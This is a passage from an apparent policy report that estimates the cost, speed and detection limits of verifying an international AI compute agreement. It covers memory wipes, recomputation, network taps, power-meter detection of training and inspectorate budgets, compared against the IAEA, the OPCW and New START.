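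This figure is a corrected one, because Amodo's first analysis left out part of the requirement to use only robust labels, which affected the calculated wipe time. The estimate covers filling the memory but not the challenges that follow, for which Amodo had not yet published timings. The challenges may be short, because the inspecting party can prepare its answers in advance.

A larger safety margin would lengthen the wipe only moderately. By Amodo's approximate rule, the work per label grows with the square of the logarithm of γ. If inspectors feared a host had hashing hardware 16 times as fast as Amodo's, they could make γ 16 times as large. The wipe would then take nearly 70 minutes, roughly 60% longer than before.

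Disks are a much bigger problem. Amodo filled a one-terabyte drive with an advertised write speed of 4,000 megabytes a second. The drive held that speed for about 12 gibibytes, until its fast cache was full, and then slowed to between 70 and 180 mebibytes a second. Filling the whole drive took about an hour and 35 minutes. At that rate, filling the disks of a GB200 system with 15 terabytes of storage could take more than 24 hours.

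The 24-hour estimate is close to a worst case because it multiplies the time for one older drive by 15. If the 15 terabytes were on four similar drives and the machine wrote to all four at once, the wipe would take about six hours. Amodo plans to test parallel writing. It is also considering data centres that keep their disks outside the compute trays, so that inspectors could wipe only the trays.

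After a disk is wiped, the host has to write its own data back to the same slow drive. If the drive was full, this takes about as long as the wipe.

All the memory must be full at the same moment. If inspectors wiped one disk and then the next, the host could move its secret data to the second disk during the first wipe, then move it back before the second wipe. The host could do the same between trays, because the links between them carry data too fast for outsiders to follow easily. So the whole cluster has to stop at the same time, unless inspectors can split it into groups that can't communicate.

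Wiping the cluster one group at a time lets the other groups keep serving customers, but it uses just as many accelerator-hours, because every machine is still idle for 43 minutes. A training run that needs all the groups would have to stop for each wipe, so it would lose less time if the whole cluster were wiped at once.

### The cost for 100,000 accelerators

If all trays fill their memory in parallel, wiping a large cluster takes no longer than wiping a small one. A site with 100,000 accelerators loses 71,250 accelerator-hours in 43 minutes and 2.4 million in 24 hours. The table below uses the two EconoTimes prices and a third price, $6.22 for the GB200 itself, which was the lowest listing in GPUTable's *Live Cloud GPU Prices* in early September.

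| Price per accelerator-hour | Working memory only (43 minutes) | With disks (24 hours) | Each extra hour of restarting |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2.74 (H100, transactions) | $195,000 | $6.6 million | $274,000 |
| $6.22 (GB200, lowest listing) | $443,000 | $14.9 million | $622,000 |
| $9.52 (B200, late November) | $678,000 | $22.8 million | $952,000 |

The B200 price is the best guide for new hardware because the GB200 uses accelerators of the same generation and because the lowest listed price understates what most customers pay. An hour of restarting costs more than the 43-minute wipe, so a trial that timed only the wipe would miss more than half of the cost.

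How often inspectors wipe the cluster matters more than any of these prices.

| Frequency of wipes | Capacity lost, 43 minutes | Capacity lost, 43 minutes plus an hour to restart | Capacity lost, 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly | 0.01% | 0.02% | 0.3% |
| Monthly | 0.1% | 0.2% | 3.3% |
| Weekly | 0.4% | 1.0% | 14% |
| Daily | 3.0% | 7.1% | 100% |

A site of this size could complete a training run of 10²⁵ operations in about three days, so it could start and finish one between monthly or even weekly wipes. Those wipes would still be useful if network taps stopped the finished model from leaving the site, because the next wipe would destroy it. Without taps, inspectors would have to wipe the site about every two days. The site would lose 3.6% of its capacity with an hour's restart each time, or half if each wipe took 24 hours.

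### Ordinary interruptions

Large clusters often stop even without inspections. Meta's paper on its Llama 3 models (2024) reports 466 interruptions in 54 days of training on about 16,000 H100s. Of these, 419 were unexpected, about one every three hours, and hardware faults caused most of them. The run still spent more than 90% of the time on useful training. A weekly wipe with an hour's restart would have taken less than 1% of those 54 days, compared with the up to 10% that the run lost anyway.

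The figures are two years old, and newer clusters may be more or less reliable. The comparison also makes wipes look a little less disruptive than they are, because Meta's engineers had automated much of the recovery from ordinary faults, whereas after a wipe the host has to reload every machine. On the other hand, 47 of Meta's interruptions were planned, for work such as updating software. A host that stops for maintenance almost every day could schedule many wipes and server checks during those stops.

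Replacement rates give a much lower baseline. At the yearly rate of 0.45% that Avellar and Grunewald cite, a site with 100,000 accelerators would replace about 450 a year, or a little more than one a day. At the same rate, Meta would have replaced only 11 accelerators in the 54 days in which its cluster had 419 unexpected stops. Most faults therefore end with a restart or a repair rather than a new chip. The replacement rate is the right baseline for judging return requests, but it greatly understates how often a cluster already loses working time.

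### Recomputing a sample of the work

Overhead deserves as much attention as wipes. At the B200 price, a 1% overhead on 100,000 accelerators costs $83 million a year, as much as 123 wipes of 43 minutes each.

Recomputation could slow a cluster down because it needs results that someone else can reproduce exactly and machines on which to reproduce them. Exact reproduction is difficult because accelerators round after each addition, so the order of the additions affects the answer. If a machine rounds to whole numbers, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101. The order depends on the type of chip, the software and the batch size, which is the number of customers' requests that the machine handles together. An inspecting party that gets a slightly different answer can't tell whether the difference comes from rounding or cheating.

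One solution is to keep the order of calculations the same for every batch size. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) reports that an early version by Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, reduced throughput by about 20%. On 100,000 accelerators, that loss would come to $1.7 billion a year. The Chinese developer DeepSeek has since reported minimal overhead for its own version.

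Cankaya, a researcher at MIRI, instead leaves the software unchanged. If the host records the conditions of each calculation, the inspecting party can repeat the additions in the same order. Most of these conditions rarely change: the chip type, the model, the software versions and the way the model is divided among chips. Only the batch size changes constantly, and the host can record it as one whole number per step.

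Cankaya ran models from several developers on rented NVIDIA accelerators with two widely used, unmodified software packages. Repeated runs under the same conditions gave results identical to the last bit. The exceptions came from a few compressed-model routines that add parallel results in whatever order they arrive.

Cankaya also built a program that imitates four types of NVIDIA accelerator on ordinary processors. It matched all 71 million intermediate values for one main component of a small model with four billion parameters, run on a 4,000-token text.

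These results support the claim in the paper's title, but only for inference, the running of finished models. The paper didn't test training, which uses more routines in which the order of additions can vary. Alternatives with a fixed order exist, and Cankaya says that leading developers already prefer them. The paper also tested only NVIDIA chips, and the imitation program doesn't yet handle the mixture-of-experts design that most leading models use. The claim of no performance loss is based on the host's software staying unchanged, and measuring speed in a busy data centre would provide stronger evidence.

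The inspecting party needs surprisingly few machines, for the same reason that a chip count needs few checks. Checking 3,200 random records has a 96% chance of finding at least one false record if 0.1% are false. For a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token and records of 6,000 tokens each, Cankaya calculates:

2 × 10¹¹ × 3,200 × 6,000 ≈ 3.8 × 10¹⁸ operations

Three large server processors could do this in a day, or about 30 if imitating the accelerators' rounding slows the work tenfold. The sample is about 0.001% of the computing behind a day's traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models.

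The most demanding case in Cankaya's paper, with 32,000 records of 100,000 tokens each, would need more than the tens to hundreds of processors that Cankaya concludes would be enough. The paper's figure of 275 processors for this case leaves out the slowdown and assumes that the processors run at full speed. At the 60% of full speed that the paper assumes elsewhere, the case needs about 460 processors, or about 4,600 with the tenfold slowdown. That is still few compared with 100,000 accelerators, and running the checks on accelerators would reduce the number.

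A sample that can detect falsification when only 0.1% of records are false would be sensitive enough for many agreements. At a site with 100,000 accelerators, for example, secretly performing 10²⁵ operations over a year would take about 0.8% of capacity. But if the host hides a lot of computing behind a few false records, the share of records that are false could be far smaller than the share of computing that is hidden. The inspecting party would therefore need limits on how much computing a single record can represent.

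Zero-knowledge proofs could replace trusted machines. The host would prove mathematically that a declared calculation produced a declared output, without revealing the model. The proofs are slow, but here too the work can be reduced by checking only a sample of calculations. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, cites a test in which one older accelerator took 803 seconds to prove a single pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens. At that speed, 30 such accelerators could prove 3,200 samples a day. Proofs for leading models would take longer because the models are much larger and their records longer. The proofs also don't yet reproduce the accelerators' exact rounding.

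### Fingerprinting network traffic

A network tap can record everything that passes over a link without revealing the contents to the inspecting party. The tap computes a hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, of each piece of traffic and sends only the hashes out of the building. The host keeps the original data. If the inspecting party later picks a hash, the host must produce the matching data and identify the declared job that they came from.

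Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, designed a gateway that does this for all traffic between a data centre and the outside world. It also rewrites each packet's technical labels and changes its timing, because a host could hide messages in either. Optical splitters let the host see every bit that the inspecting party receives. The design has not been tested, so nobody has measured how much it would slow traffic.

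Network taps would probably slow a facility's service very little. Language models take 10 to 100 milliseconds to produce each token, so customers wouldn't notice a much shorter delay at the edge of the building. Cankaya's note on taps also estimates that 256 accelerators serving customers send out less than one gigabit per second, which an inexpensive network card could handle. Stock exchanges already use similar devices to record high-speed trading.

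Reliability is a more serious concern than speed. If a tap that relays traffic fails and has no backup, everything behind it is cut off from customers. For the group of 256 accelerators that earns $100,000 a day, a one-hour failure would cost about $4,200.

Traffic between accelerators is much harder to record. During training they exchange enormous amounts of data, and even short delays reduce performance. Passive splitters avoid the delay, but Cankaya considers it infeasible to store all of this traffic and proposes sampling it at random. Taps between large groups of machines would also miss traffic that stays inside a group. Some of Google's groups contain more than 9,000 accelerators, enough to complete a leading developer's training run without sending any data through those taps.

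The low estimates for taps therefore apply mainly to sites that serve finished models. Cankaya and colleagues also note that their gateway makes it hard to get the results of secret computing out, but doesn't directly prevent the computing itself. Inspectors might still want memory wipes for that reason.

### Confidential computing

The chips' own security features could provide evidence without extra devices. With confidential computing, the chip and the server's processor produce signed reports of their identity and software. A checking service compares the reports with approved values, and the machine receives the keys to the model and data only if the reports pass. An inspecting party could use the same reports.

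NVIDIA, the manufacturer, says this check typically happens once, at start-up, and doesn't delay later requests. Confidential computing also encrypts data travelling between the processor and the accelerator, which takes some capacity for as long as the machine runs. The loss depends on how much data a job moves, so a host would have to measure it on its own workloads.

Trust is a larger obstacle than speed, because a government would have to believe reports from chips that its rival may have designed or tampered with. Cankaya's system overview rules out relying on these reports alone for this reason. Replacing insecure chips, which Baker and colleagues warn may be necessary, could also cost more than any loss of performance.

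### What "almost no cost" leaves out

On the available evidence, a data centre that serves finished models on NVIDIA chips could probably record its calculations and fingerprint its outside traffic while losing well under 1% of its capacity. The evidence does not show that verification in general would take so little capacity. No test has yet combined these methods at a working site, and the estimate leaves out several other burdens.

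Checking the samples requires its own equipment. Cankaya proposes at least three small clusters inside the host's building, which would run the same checks and compare answers. The host would trust one, the inspecting party another and a third party the last. Together they might fill only three racks. If these were GB200 racks with 72 accelerators each, they would take up the space and power of 216 accelerators, about 0.2% of a site with 100,000. The clusters would also need continuous physical protection, because they would handle the host's models and customers' data on machines its rival controls.

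The host also has to store the traffic that the taps hash. Cankaya's traffic estimate for 256 accelerators comes to about 8 terabytes a day, so a site with 200,000 would produce about 6.5 petabytes a day before compression. Most of this is repetitive packaging around each token and should compress very well. But the stored data must match the hashes exactly, so the host can discard the packaging only if it can recreate it bit for bit. The host also has to keep every old version of its models and software for as long as inspectors may ask about them.

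False alarms could bring downtime back, because a faulty memory chip or a bug can produce a mismatch that looks like cheating. At an assumed rate of one false alarm per 100,000 checks, a site with 3,200 checks a day would have about 12 false alarms a year. If each one stopped a group of 256 accelerators for a day, the host would lose about $700,000 a year at the B200 price. That is affordable, but a rate of one in 1,000 would cost about $70 million a year and make the findings almost useless.

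A wipe never clears all of a site's memory. The program that performs it has to stay in memory, and drivers and security keys take up more space. Amodo Design expects a minimal operating system to leave less than one gibibyte untouched on each machine. Network switches also have memory, which Amodo has yet to find a way to wipe. One gibibyte is little on a single machine, but a site with 100,000 accelerators has about 25,000 GB200 trays. If each tray kept one gibibyte, the host could hide about 24 tebibytes of data across them, enough for more than 20 copies of a model with a trillion parameters at one byte each. Inspectors would therefore have to limit the total unwiped memory across the site, and the host might have to accept longer wipes or simpler software to stay within that limit.

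## Time to result

Time to result is the time between the decision to inspect and a finding the inspecting party can act on. A check that places almost no burden on the host is of little use if the finding arrives after a forbidden training run has ended. Getting results sooner usually takes more equipment or more access, so negotiators must weigh speed against burden.

### From decision to finding

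An inspection has eight stages. The inspecting party chooses a site, notifies the host, travels there, gains access, collects evidence and analyses it. The host then comments on the results, and the inspecting party settles on a finding.

| Stage | New START visit | Routine chemical inspection (Schedule 3) | Chemical challenge inspection | IAEA sample analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | Inspecting country alone | OPCW, partly at random | Any member state; the Executive Council has 12 hours to stop it | IAEA's yearly plan for the state |
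| Notice | 32 hours before landing | 120 hours before arrival at the site | 12 hours before landing | 24 hours for the most sensitive plants, a week for most others |
| Travel | Up to 28 hours after landing | Within the notice period | Up to 36 hours after landing | No fixed limit |
| Access | After a briefing of up to 1 hour | After a briefing of up to 3 hours | Up to 108 hours after landing | During an inspection |
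| Evidence collection | Up to 24 hours, plus the warhead count | Up to 24 hours | Up to 84 hours | Inspectors take the sample |
| Analysis | On the spot | Preliminary findings within 24 hours | Preliminary report within 72 hours of the team's return | Shipping and laboratory work, with no fixed limit |
| Host's comments | Joint report before the team leaves | On a final report sent within 10 days | On a draft sent within 20 days | After the laboratory reports |
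| Finding | About 4 days after notice | About 7 days (preliminary) or 16 days (final report) | About 12 days (preliminary) or 39 days (final report) | Depends on the laboratory |

The totals assume minimum notice and the longest time allowed for every later stage, so many inspections would finish sooner. The ten days for the final chemical report come from *Verification*, a guide by India's National Authority (NACWC). The Chemical Weapons Convention and Part X of its verification annex set the limits for challenge inspections.

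Time on site is often a small part of the total time to a result. Inspectors at a Schedule 3 plant may collect evidence for 24 hours, about 6% of the 16 days between the notice and the final report. Doubling the size of the team would hardly make the report arrive sooner, but cutting the notice from five days to one would save four days.

In a challenge inspection, gaining access to the site is the slowest step before the report. The host may dispute where the site's boundary lies, and it has four and a half days after the inspectors land to let them inside. In that time, a data centre with 100,000 accelerators could finish a training run of 10²⁵ operations and delete the records. The inspectors may already be at the fence, where they can check departing lorries but not people or private cars. This rule makes sense for chemical equipment but not for an AI model, which fits on a drive in an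 employee's pocket.

Most of the delay with IAEA samples comes after the visit, when inspectors send them to the agency's laboratory at Seibersdorf in Austria or to a wider network that includes 26 qualified laboratories. The IAEA has saved time by moving some of this work to the plants. It helps run a laboratory at Rokkasho in Japan for samples taken there, and it can measure uranium enrichment at a plant without shipping anything. Inspectors can also check a newer type of seal on the spot instead of returning it to headquarters. An AI inspectorate would save time in the same way if it did its recomputation on trusted machines inside the host's building.

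### How the IAEA sets its deadlines

The IAEA's timeliness goals tie the permitted delay to how long a state would need to turn nuclear material into the metal parts of a weapon. The IAEA's safeguards glossary calls this the conversion time. It excludes transport and final assembly, and it assumes that the state has already built its secret workshops, practised with dummy parts and tested the rest of the weapon.

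| Starting material | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 7–10 days | One month |
| Pure compounds or unused fuel containing either | 1–3 weeks | One month |
| Spent fuel containing either | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Natural or low-enriched uranium | 3–12 months | One year |

*Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (Cochran, 2005) quoted these goals from the glossary of the time. The IAEA could extend them for states it had cleared of secret nuclear activity.

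Cochran accepted 7–10 days as realistic for metal, because he calculated that Los Alamos had made the last uranium parts for the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less. He was puzzled that the inspection goal for the same material was a month. A state that diverted metal just after an inspection could have the parts ready three weeks before the next one. He also thought that even a month was too short for diplomacy to stop the weapon. In his view, budgets and reluctant states kept inspections less frequent than the goals required.

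Both criticisms are sound, but the goals still have some use. A state planning a diversion has to expect exposure within weeks, which may be enough to deter it. The goals are least effective against a state that no longer minds exposure once it has the weapon.

### A timeliness test for AI

A result is timely if it arrives before the violation has paid off and while a response is still possible. In the worst case, the violation begins just after a check, so the test is:

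wait for the next check + time to result + time to respond < time until the violation pays off

The illustrative site with 10,000 accelerators needs about 30 days for a run of 10²⁵ operations. If inspectors visit monthly and take four days to reach a finding, it could arrive on day 34, too late to stop the run. With weekly visits, the finding would arrive by day 11, leaving at least 19 days to respond, if the inspectors recognised the violation.

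The time to respond is the least studied part of the test. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of verification and enforcement methods, covers detection but does not specify a response. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes enforcement that starts with diplomacy and economic sanctions, which could easily take longer than the training run. An agreement would probably need a response that both sides accept in advance, such as an immediate pause of the suspicious work.

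The time a violation takes to produce a result is also getting harder to predict. Epoch AI found that training runs of notable models had lengthened by about 20% a year since 2010, which would give inspectors more time. But a state in a hurry could finish sooner by using more chips. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given capability by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that takes 30 days to train this year would take ten days on the same chips next year and just over three the year after.

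AI capabilities are also growing quickly. The evaluation group METR tracks the length of software tasks that AI agents can complete half the time, measured by how long the tasks take skilled humans. Globaia, a website that republishes METR's data, showed this length doubling every 129 days as of April 2026, and in November METR put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. A challenge inspection can take 39 days, roughly a third of either doubling time. Deadlines in an AI agreement should therefore shorten over time, or at least be reviewed every year.

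### A training run that lasts weeks

Power meters look like the fastest way to catch a long training run. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026), Kimpson, Baker and Graham simulated a meter outside a data centre. In large training runs, the accelerators calculate together and then exchange results, about once a second, so the site's power draw rises and falls in a regular rhythm. The rhythm drifts when a chip overheats or a network link slows down. The researchers tracked it with a method used in sonar and gravitational-wave searches, which needs only two power readings a second.

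When the simulated operator made no attempt to hide, the tracker recognised at least 96% of training runs from five minutes of data. Most disguises barely affected it. The most effective one randomly varied the amount of work in each training step, but the tracker still flagged 44% of these runs within an hour and 87% within a day. Some of the remaining runs would have gone undetected however long the monitoring lasted. In a small training experiment, this disguise also required 93% more computing to reach the same result. At that rate, a 30-day run would take 58 days, which would give inspectors more time even if the disguise worked for a while.

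These results come from a model of a data centre, and the researchers had no measurements from real inference sites to check it against. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) reports a test on real hardware, though with only one accelerator and a small AI model. A sensor clamped around the power cable recorded the current the chip drew during permitted work, and software then flagged anything that looked different. It caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared work, with a median delay of three seconds. The training was not disguised in ways tailored to defeat the detector, which a determined state would attempt.

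Recomputation takes longer, perhaps one or two days if the inspecting party has enough machines to check each day's sample, but this is fast enough for a 30-day run. It would catch hidden training if the host invented records to account for the missing computing time, but might miss it if the host declared its chips idle.

### A model copied out in hours

A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. A thief could send it out of a building in a little over two hours over a one-gigabit-per-second link. Cankaya estimates that a site with 200,000 accelerators serving customers might send out several hundred times as much traffic as that, so the theft could be hard to notice.

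No visit or video call would be fast enough to stop a copy from leaving, and even an instant alarm would help only if something cut the connection automatically. Once a copy has left, later evidence could still support penalties, but nobody can be sure of getting every copy back.

Slowing the copying down makes more sense. If a site that only trains models could send out no more than 10 megabits a second, copying the model would take about nine days. A site that serves customers couldn't work under that limit. Cankaya's design for a gateway that fingerprints all outside traffic would suit such a site better, but guards would still have to search people for drives.

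### Chips moved between visits

Moving chips is a slower violation, because they are of no use until someone installs them elsewhere. If a host moved 5,000 of its 10,000 accelerators to a secret site, those 5,000 would need about 58 days to perform 10²⁵ operations, plus the time to move and install them. A monthly visit would therefore come soon enough, even if inspectors took four days to reach a finding, but a yearly visit would usually be too late.

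Location checks by signal delay are quicker, and Avellar and Grunewald describe them as nearly real-time. A chip that stops responding may be broken, switched off or in transit, so inspectors can conclude little from one case. If 5,000 chips stopped responding on the same day, that would justify a call to the host and a video tour within hours. Operators could try to fake the signals with faster connections, so the checks are better used to prompt an inspection than to replace one.

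Declaration rules can also shorten the wait. New START gave each country five days to report that a missile had left its launcher, according to the *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*. A similar rule for large chip movements would let inspectors treat an unreported absence as a violation without first proving where the chips had gone.

The table compares the main methods. The times are rough estimates that assume the equipment works and the host cooperates.

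| Method | Time to result | 30-day training run | Model copied out in two hours | 5,000 chips moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visit | About 4 days | Fast enough if weekly or prompted by an alarm | Too slow | Fast enough if monthly |
| Remote video | Hours to a few days | Shows the machines but not their use | Too slow | Fast enough if monthly |
| Location check by signal delay | Minutes, for a connected chip | Doesn't show use | Doesn't show copying | Fast enough if daily |
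| Recomputation | 1–2 days | Fast enough, but checks only declared work | Too slow | Doesn't show location |

### What faster results demand from the host

Visits alone can meet the test only if they are frequent. Weekly visits to 300 data centres would total 15,600 a year. Permanent equipment requires far fewer visits but monitors the site continuously.

How much the equipment reveals depends largely on where it is installed. A meter on a building's main power supply can show when the site is busy and perhaps whether it is training, but does not reveal models or customer data. Kimpson's sensor is faster and more sensitive, but putting one on every chip would mean 10,000 sensors inside the racks of the illustrative site. The host could also force the inspecting party to measure closer to the accelerators by installing batteries between them and the meter, which could smooth out the power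 draw. Some operators may install such batteries anyway to protect the electricity grid. If the batteries were inside the racks, the meter would have to go there too.

Fast sensors also take inspectors' time to set up and test. Kimpson's software needs recordings of every kind of permitted work on the host's own hardware. With recordings from only one session, it wrongly flagged 29% of the same kind of work on other days, so inspectors would need to record on several days. They would also have to watch the host closely, because adding a minute and a half of training to the 28 minutes of recordings that set the alarm threshold made the detector miss one form of hidden training completely. The detector raised no extra alarms, so nothing would have alerted inspectors to the failure. They would need to test the detector regularly by running known training on the host's machines, which uses some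 of the host's computing time.

A meter on the main supply, backed by visits after an alarm, seems the best compromise for most sites. It would be fast enough for a run of several weeks and would reveal much less than sensors in the racks. If a run could finish in three days, inspectors might have to accept more intrusion or rely on keeping the finished model inside the building until the next memory wipe.

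### The cost of false alarms

Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear safeguards, which leads to an investigation but doesn't prove a violation. The alarm may take seconds, but the time to result also includes the time needed to explain it.

Kimpson and colleagues recorded three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days without a large training run. If inspectors ran the same daily test at 300 data centres, they could expect about 160 false alarms a year. Visiting a site after each one would take about nine times New START's annual quota of 18 inspections. Real sites might produce more false alarms, because servers that process long prompts or large batches of requests can have a rhythm similar to that of training.

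Sensors on individual chips could raise far more false alarms. Kimpson's detector raised one in 8.8 hours of declared work on a single accelerator. One event is too few for a reliable rate, but at that rate 10,000 accelerators would produce about 27,000 false alarms a day. Inspectors could ignore most of them by acting only when hundreds of chips raised alarms together, as they would in a large training run, but small runs would then be easier to hide. A new service would also set off alarms until inspectors had recorded it, so hosts might have to delay launches.

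The burden of a false alarm depends heavily on what the host has to do while it waits. A site with 10,000 accelerators that had to pause the suspicious work would lose $9.1 million during a four-day visit, at the B200 price of $9.52 an hour. Recomputation that settled the alarm in one day would reduce the loss to $2.3 million. Across 160 false alarms a year at sites of that size, that would save about $1.1 billion. Without a pause, the host loses almost nothing, but a real violation could continue for those four days. The agreement could let the host keep working if it gives inspectors its records within hours, and require a pause only if the records are missing or don't match.

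## Cost per facility and cost of a whole regime

Governments deciding whether to sign an AI agreement would need to know its total annual cost, which they can't work out from the price of one visit or one idle accelerator alone. An inspectorate also pays for offices, laboratories and software, and the companies it inspects bear costs that don't appear in its budget.

The cost of inspection can mean at least three things. The marginal cost is the cost of one more visit, mainly for travel, inspectors' time and samples. The full cost per facility is everything the inspecting party spends in a year, including headquarters, laboratories and development, divided by the number of facilities. The total regime cost is the inspecting party's total spending plus what host companies and their governments spend and the value of the computing that hosts lose.

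### Cheap or expensive chemical inspections

The OPCW has a budget of €82.9 million for 2026, of which €33.2 million, or 40%, is for verification. In 2027 the total falls to €82.0 million, but the verification budget rises to €34.2 million as the number of industry inspections increases from 210 to 241. These figures give three very different costs per inspection.

| Calculation | Cost per industry inspection |
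|---|---|
| Increase in the verification budget in 2027, divided by the 31 extra inspections | €31,000 |
| Verification budget for 2026, divided by 210 inspections | €158,000 |
| Whole OPCW budget for 2026, divided by 210 inspections | €395,000 |

The lowest figure, €31,000, is a rough marginal cost, calculated as if the whole increase pays for the extra visits, although some of it may cover higher salaries or other work. The middle figure is too high for an average, because the verification budget also pays for inspections of chemical weapons and former weapons factories. The highest, €395,000, includes help for member states and other work that has little to do with visiting factories. Supporters of inspections could therefore quote a much lower cost than opponents while using the same budget.

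None of the three includes the host's costs. In 2006, American companies reported an average cost per inspection of roughly $40,000 at today's prices. At that rate, 210 inspections would cost companies about $8 million a year, much less than the OPCW spends. But the US Defense Department's 1993 estimate for large sites with many secrets is $460,000 to $1.15 million at today's prices. If every site were at the top of that range, companies would pay about $240 million a year, nearly three times the OPCW's entire budget.

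### What the IAEA spends on safeguards

The IAEA's regular budget comes mostly from compulsory contributions by its member states. *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (IAEA, 2025) also lists work that the regular budget doesn't cover, for which the agency has to find donors.

| Nuclear verification in 2026 | Amount |
|---|---|
| Regular budget, running costs | €171.4 million |
| Regular budget, capital investment | €1.0 million |
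| Voluntary money sought for running costs | €40.2 million |
| Voluntary money sought for capital investment | €11.1 million |
| Total | €223.7 million |

Almost a quarter of what the agency wants to spend is outside its regular budget. The share is highest for capital investment, where the agency seeks €11 from donors for every €1 in the regular budget. An AI inspectorate that relied on network taps and trusted machines would need a lot of capital, so it would be especially vulnerable to a shortfall in donations if its members funded it in the same way.

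Even the €223.7 million excludes most central administration, for which the IAEA budgets €94.6 million separately. Verification accounts for about half of the agency's other running costs, so adding a proportional share of administration, €47.5 million, brings the total to about €271 million.

The agency's annual budget also understates what it costs to employ an inspector today, because the agency pays for retired staff's health insurance year by year and sets nothing aside for the future. At the end of 2023, it owed €409 million for this insurance across all its departments.

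The table below divides three versions of the total by the latest activity figures: about 3,150 verifications and 1,380 facilities and locations in 2024, and 14,302 field days in 2023. The 2024 spending figures come from *The Agency's Financial Statements for 2024* (IAEA, 2025).

| What the total includes | Yearly total | Per verification | Per facility or location | Per field day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
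| Regular running costs, as spent in 2024 | €164.4 million | €52,000 | €119,000 | €11,500 |
| Full 2026 verification budget, including the voluntary money sought | €223.7 million | €71,000 | €162,000 | €15,600 |
| The same, plus half of central administration | €271.2 million | €86,000 | €197,000 | €19,000 |

The second and third rows combine a 2026 budget with activity from earlier years and assume that donors provide everything the agency asks for, so they are upper estimates of actual spending. The first row is too low because it leaves out voluntary contributions.

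The cost per facility is the least useful of these averages for planning because it combines small laboratories with reprocessing plants. The cost per field day is better because it at least reflects how long inspectors stay. It also includes the cost of analysts in Vienna, laboratories, satellite images and inspectors' desk time, so it isn't a daily wage.

The marginal cost of a visit is much lower. The IAEA's regular budget allows €18.2 million for all staff travel in 2026. Even if inspectors made all of those trips, travel would cost less than €5,800 per verification. Inspectors earn between $80,000 and $130,000 a year, according to Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (2026). At the higher salary and 220 working days a year, 4.7 field days cost about €2,600 in pay. Travel and pay together come to roughly €8,000, about a sixth of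 the lowest average in the table. Adding a few visits to an existing programme is therefore cheap, but an AI inspectorate would first have to build one.

### The price of distrust

Costs also vary widely between countries. In 2015, Iran agreed with six world powers to limit its nuclear programme and accept extra monitoring. The IAEA (2025) put the cost of that monitoring, together with Iran's additional protocol, at €10.4 million a year, on top of the cost of ordinary safeguards there. By comparison, the agency's regular verification spending in 2024 averaged less than €0.9 million for each of the 191 states with safeguards agreements.

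Iran is a better guide than the average to what an agreement between distrustful rivals might cost, although it is a single case and its enrichment plants need far more attention than most facilities. Donors paid €4.6 million of the €10.4 million, which shows that such work can come to depend on them.

New START's cost is harder to estimate because the treaty had no inspectorate with its own budget. Each country paid for its own teams and escorts through its defence ministry and other agencies. At the IAEA's lowest rate per field day, a visit by ten inspectors lasting about four days would cost around $500,000, using the United Nations' average 2024 exchange rate of $1.08 per euro. Eighteen such visits a year would cost about $9 million. These figures are only illustrative, since military inspectors have different salaries and support staff, and they exclude the cost of the treaty offices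 that kept every base ready.

### When budgets stand still

The IAEA's regular budget for 2026 is the same in nominal terms as in 2025. The agency's usual adjustment for inflation would have raised it by 3.8%, but member states wanted no increase. The draft budget for 2027 omits the adjustment again. The G-77 and China (2026), a group of developing countries, described this to the agency's governing board as another reduction of 3.8%. After two years, the budget would be about 7% lower than with the usual adjustments.

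The *Financial Statements of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons* (2025) describe the OPCW's budget for 2024 and 2025 as making up for more than a decade of lost purchasing power. Member states approved that increase and cut the number of industry inspections in the same budget.

When an inspectorate's budget is frozen, the cost per facility is a poor measure of efficiency. If the number of data centres doubled, the cost per facility would halve, but only because inspectors would have half as much money for each one. An inspectorate under an AI agreement should report the cost per facility alongside the number of visits and what inspectors can detect during them.

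An inspectorate also has to protect what it learns. The OPCW upgraded its physical security after demonstrators broke into its headquarters in 2021, and it estimates that the remaining perimeter work, including a new fence and gates, will cost €6 million. It has also built a new secure computing environment for its most sensitive information. An AI inspectorate that held details of the world's leading data centres would be an obvious target for spies, and it might have to spend a larger share of its budget on security than the OPCW does.

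### Prices for AI verification

Most available prices for AI verification are for single pieces of equipment. Location checks by signal delay are among the cheapest methods. The server costs that Avellar and Grunewald report come to between $2.50 and $12.50 per accelerator a year when spread over a million accelerators. The cost depends mainly on how many servers the network needs, so adding a data centre near an existing server would cost very little.

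Taps for the outside connections of a large site are also cheap to buy, at less than $5 per accelerator by Cankaya's estimate. Trusted machines for recomputation are much more expensive. Three racks with 216 accelerators in total would cost about $6.5 million at $30,000 per accelerator, not including the cost of building a secure room for them.

These are engineering estimates for equipment that nobody has used in an inspection regime. They leave out most operating costs, such as salaries for the people who investigate a failed location check or a mismatch in the records. The $450 million request for the Bureau of Industry and Security, by contrast, is too broad to be a good guide, because it covers all the bureau's work on export controls, and checking AI chips is only part of that work.

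### An example with 100 facilities

Suppose an agreement covers 100 facilities with 10,000 accelerators each, and six inspectors visit each facility four times a year for three days. The time they spend on site is:

100 facilities × 4 visits × 6 inspectors × 3 days = 7,200 inspector-days

The IAEA's rate is for field days, which include travel and rest, so multiplying it by 7,200 would give too low a price. If each inspector also spends a day travelling in each direction, a three-day visit takes five field days:

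100 facilities × 4 visits × 6 inspectors × 5 days = 12,000 field days

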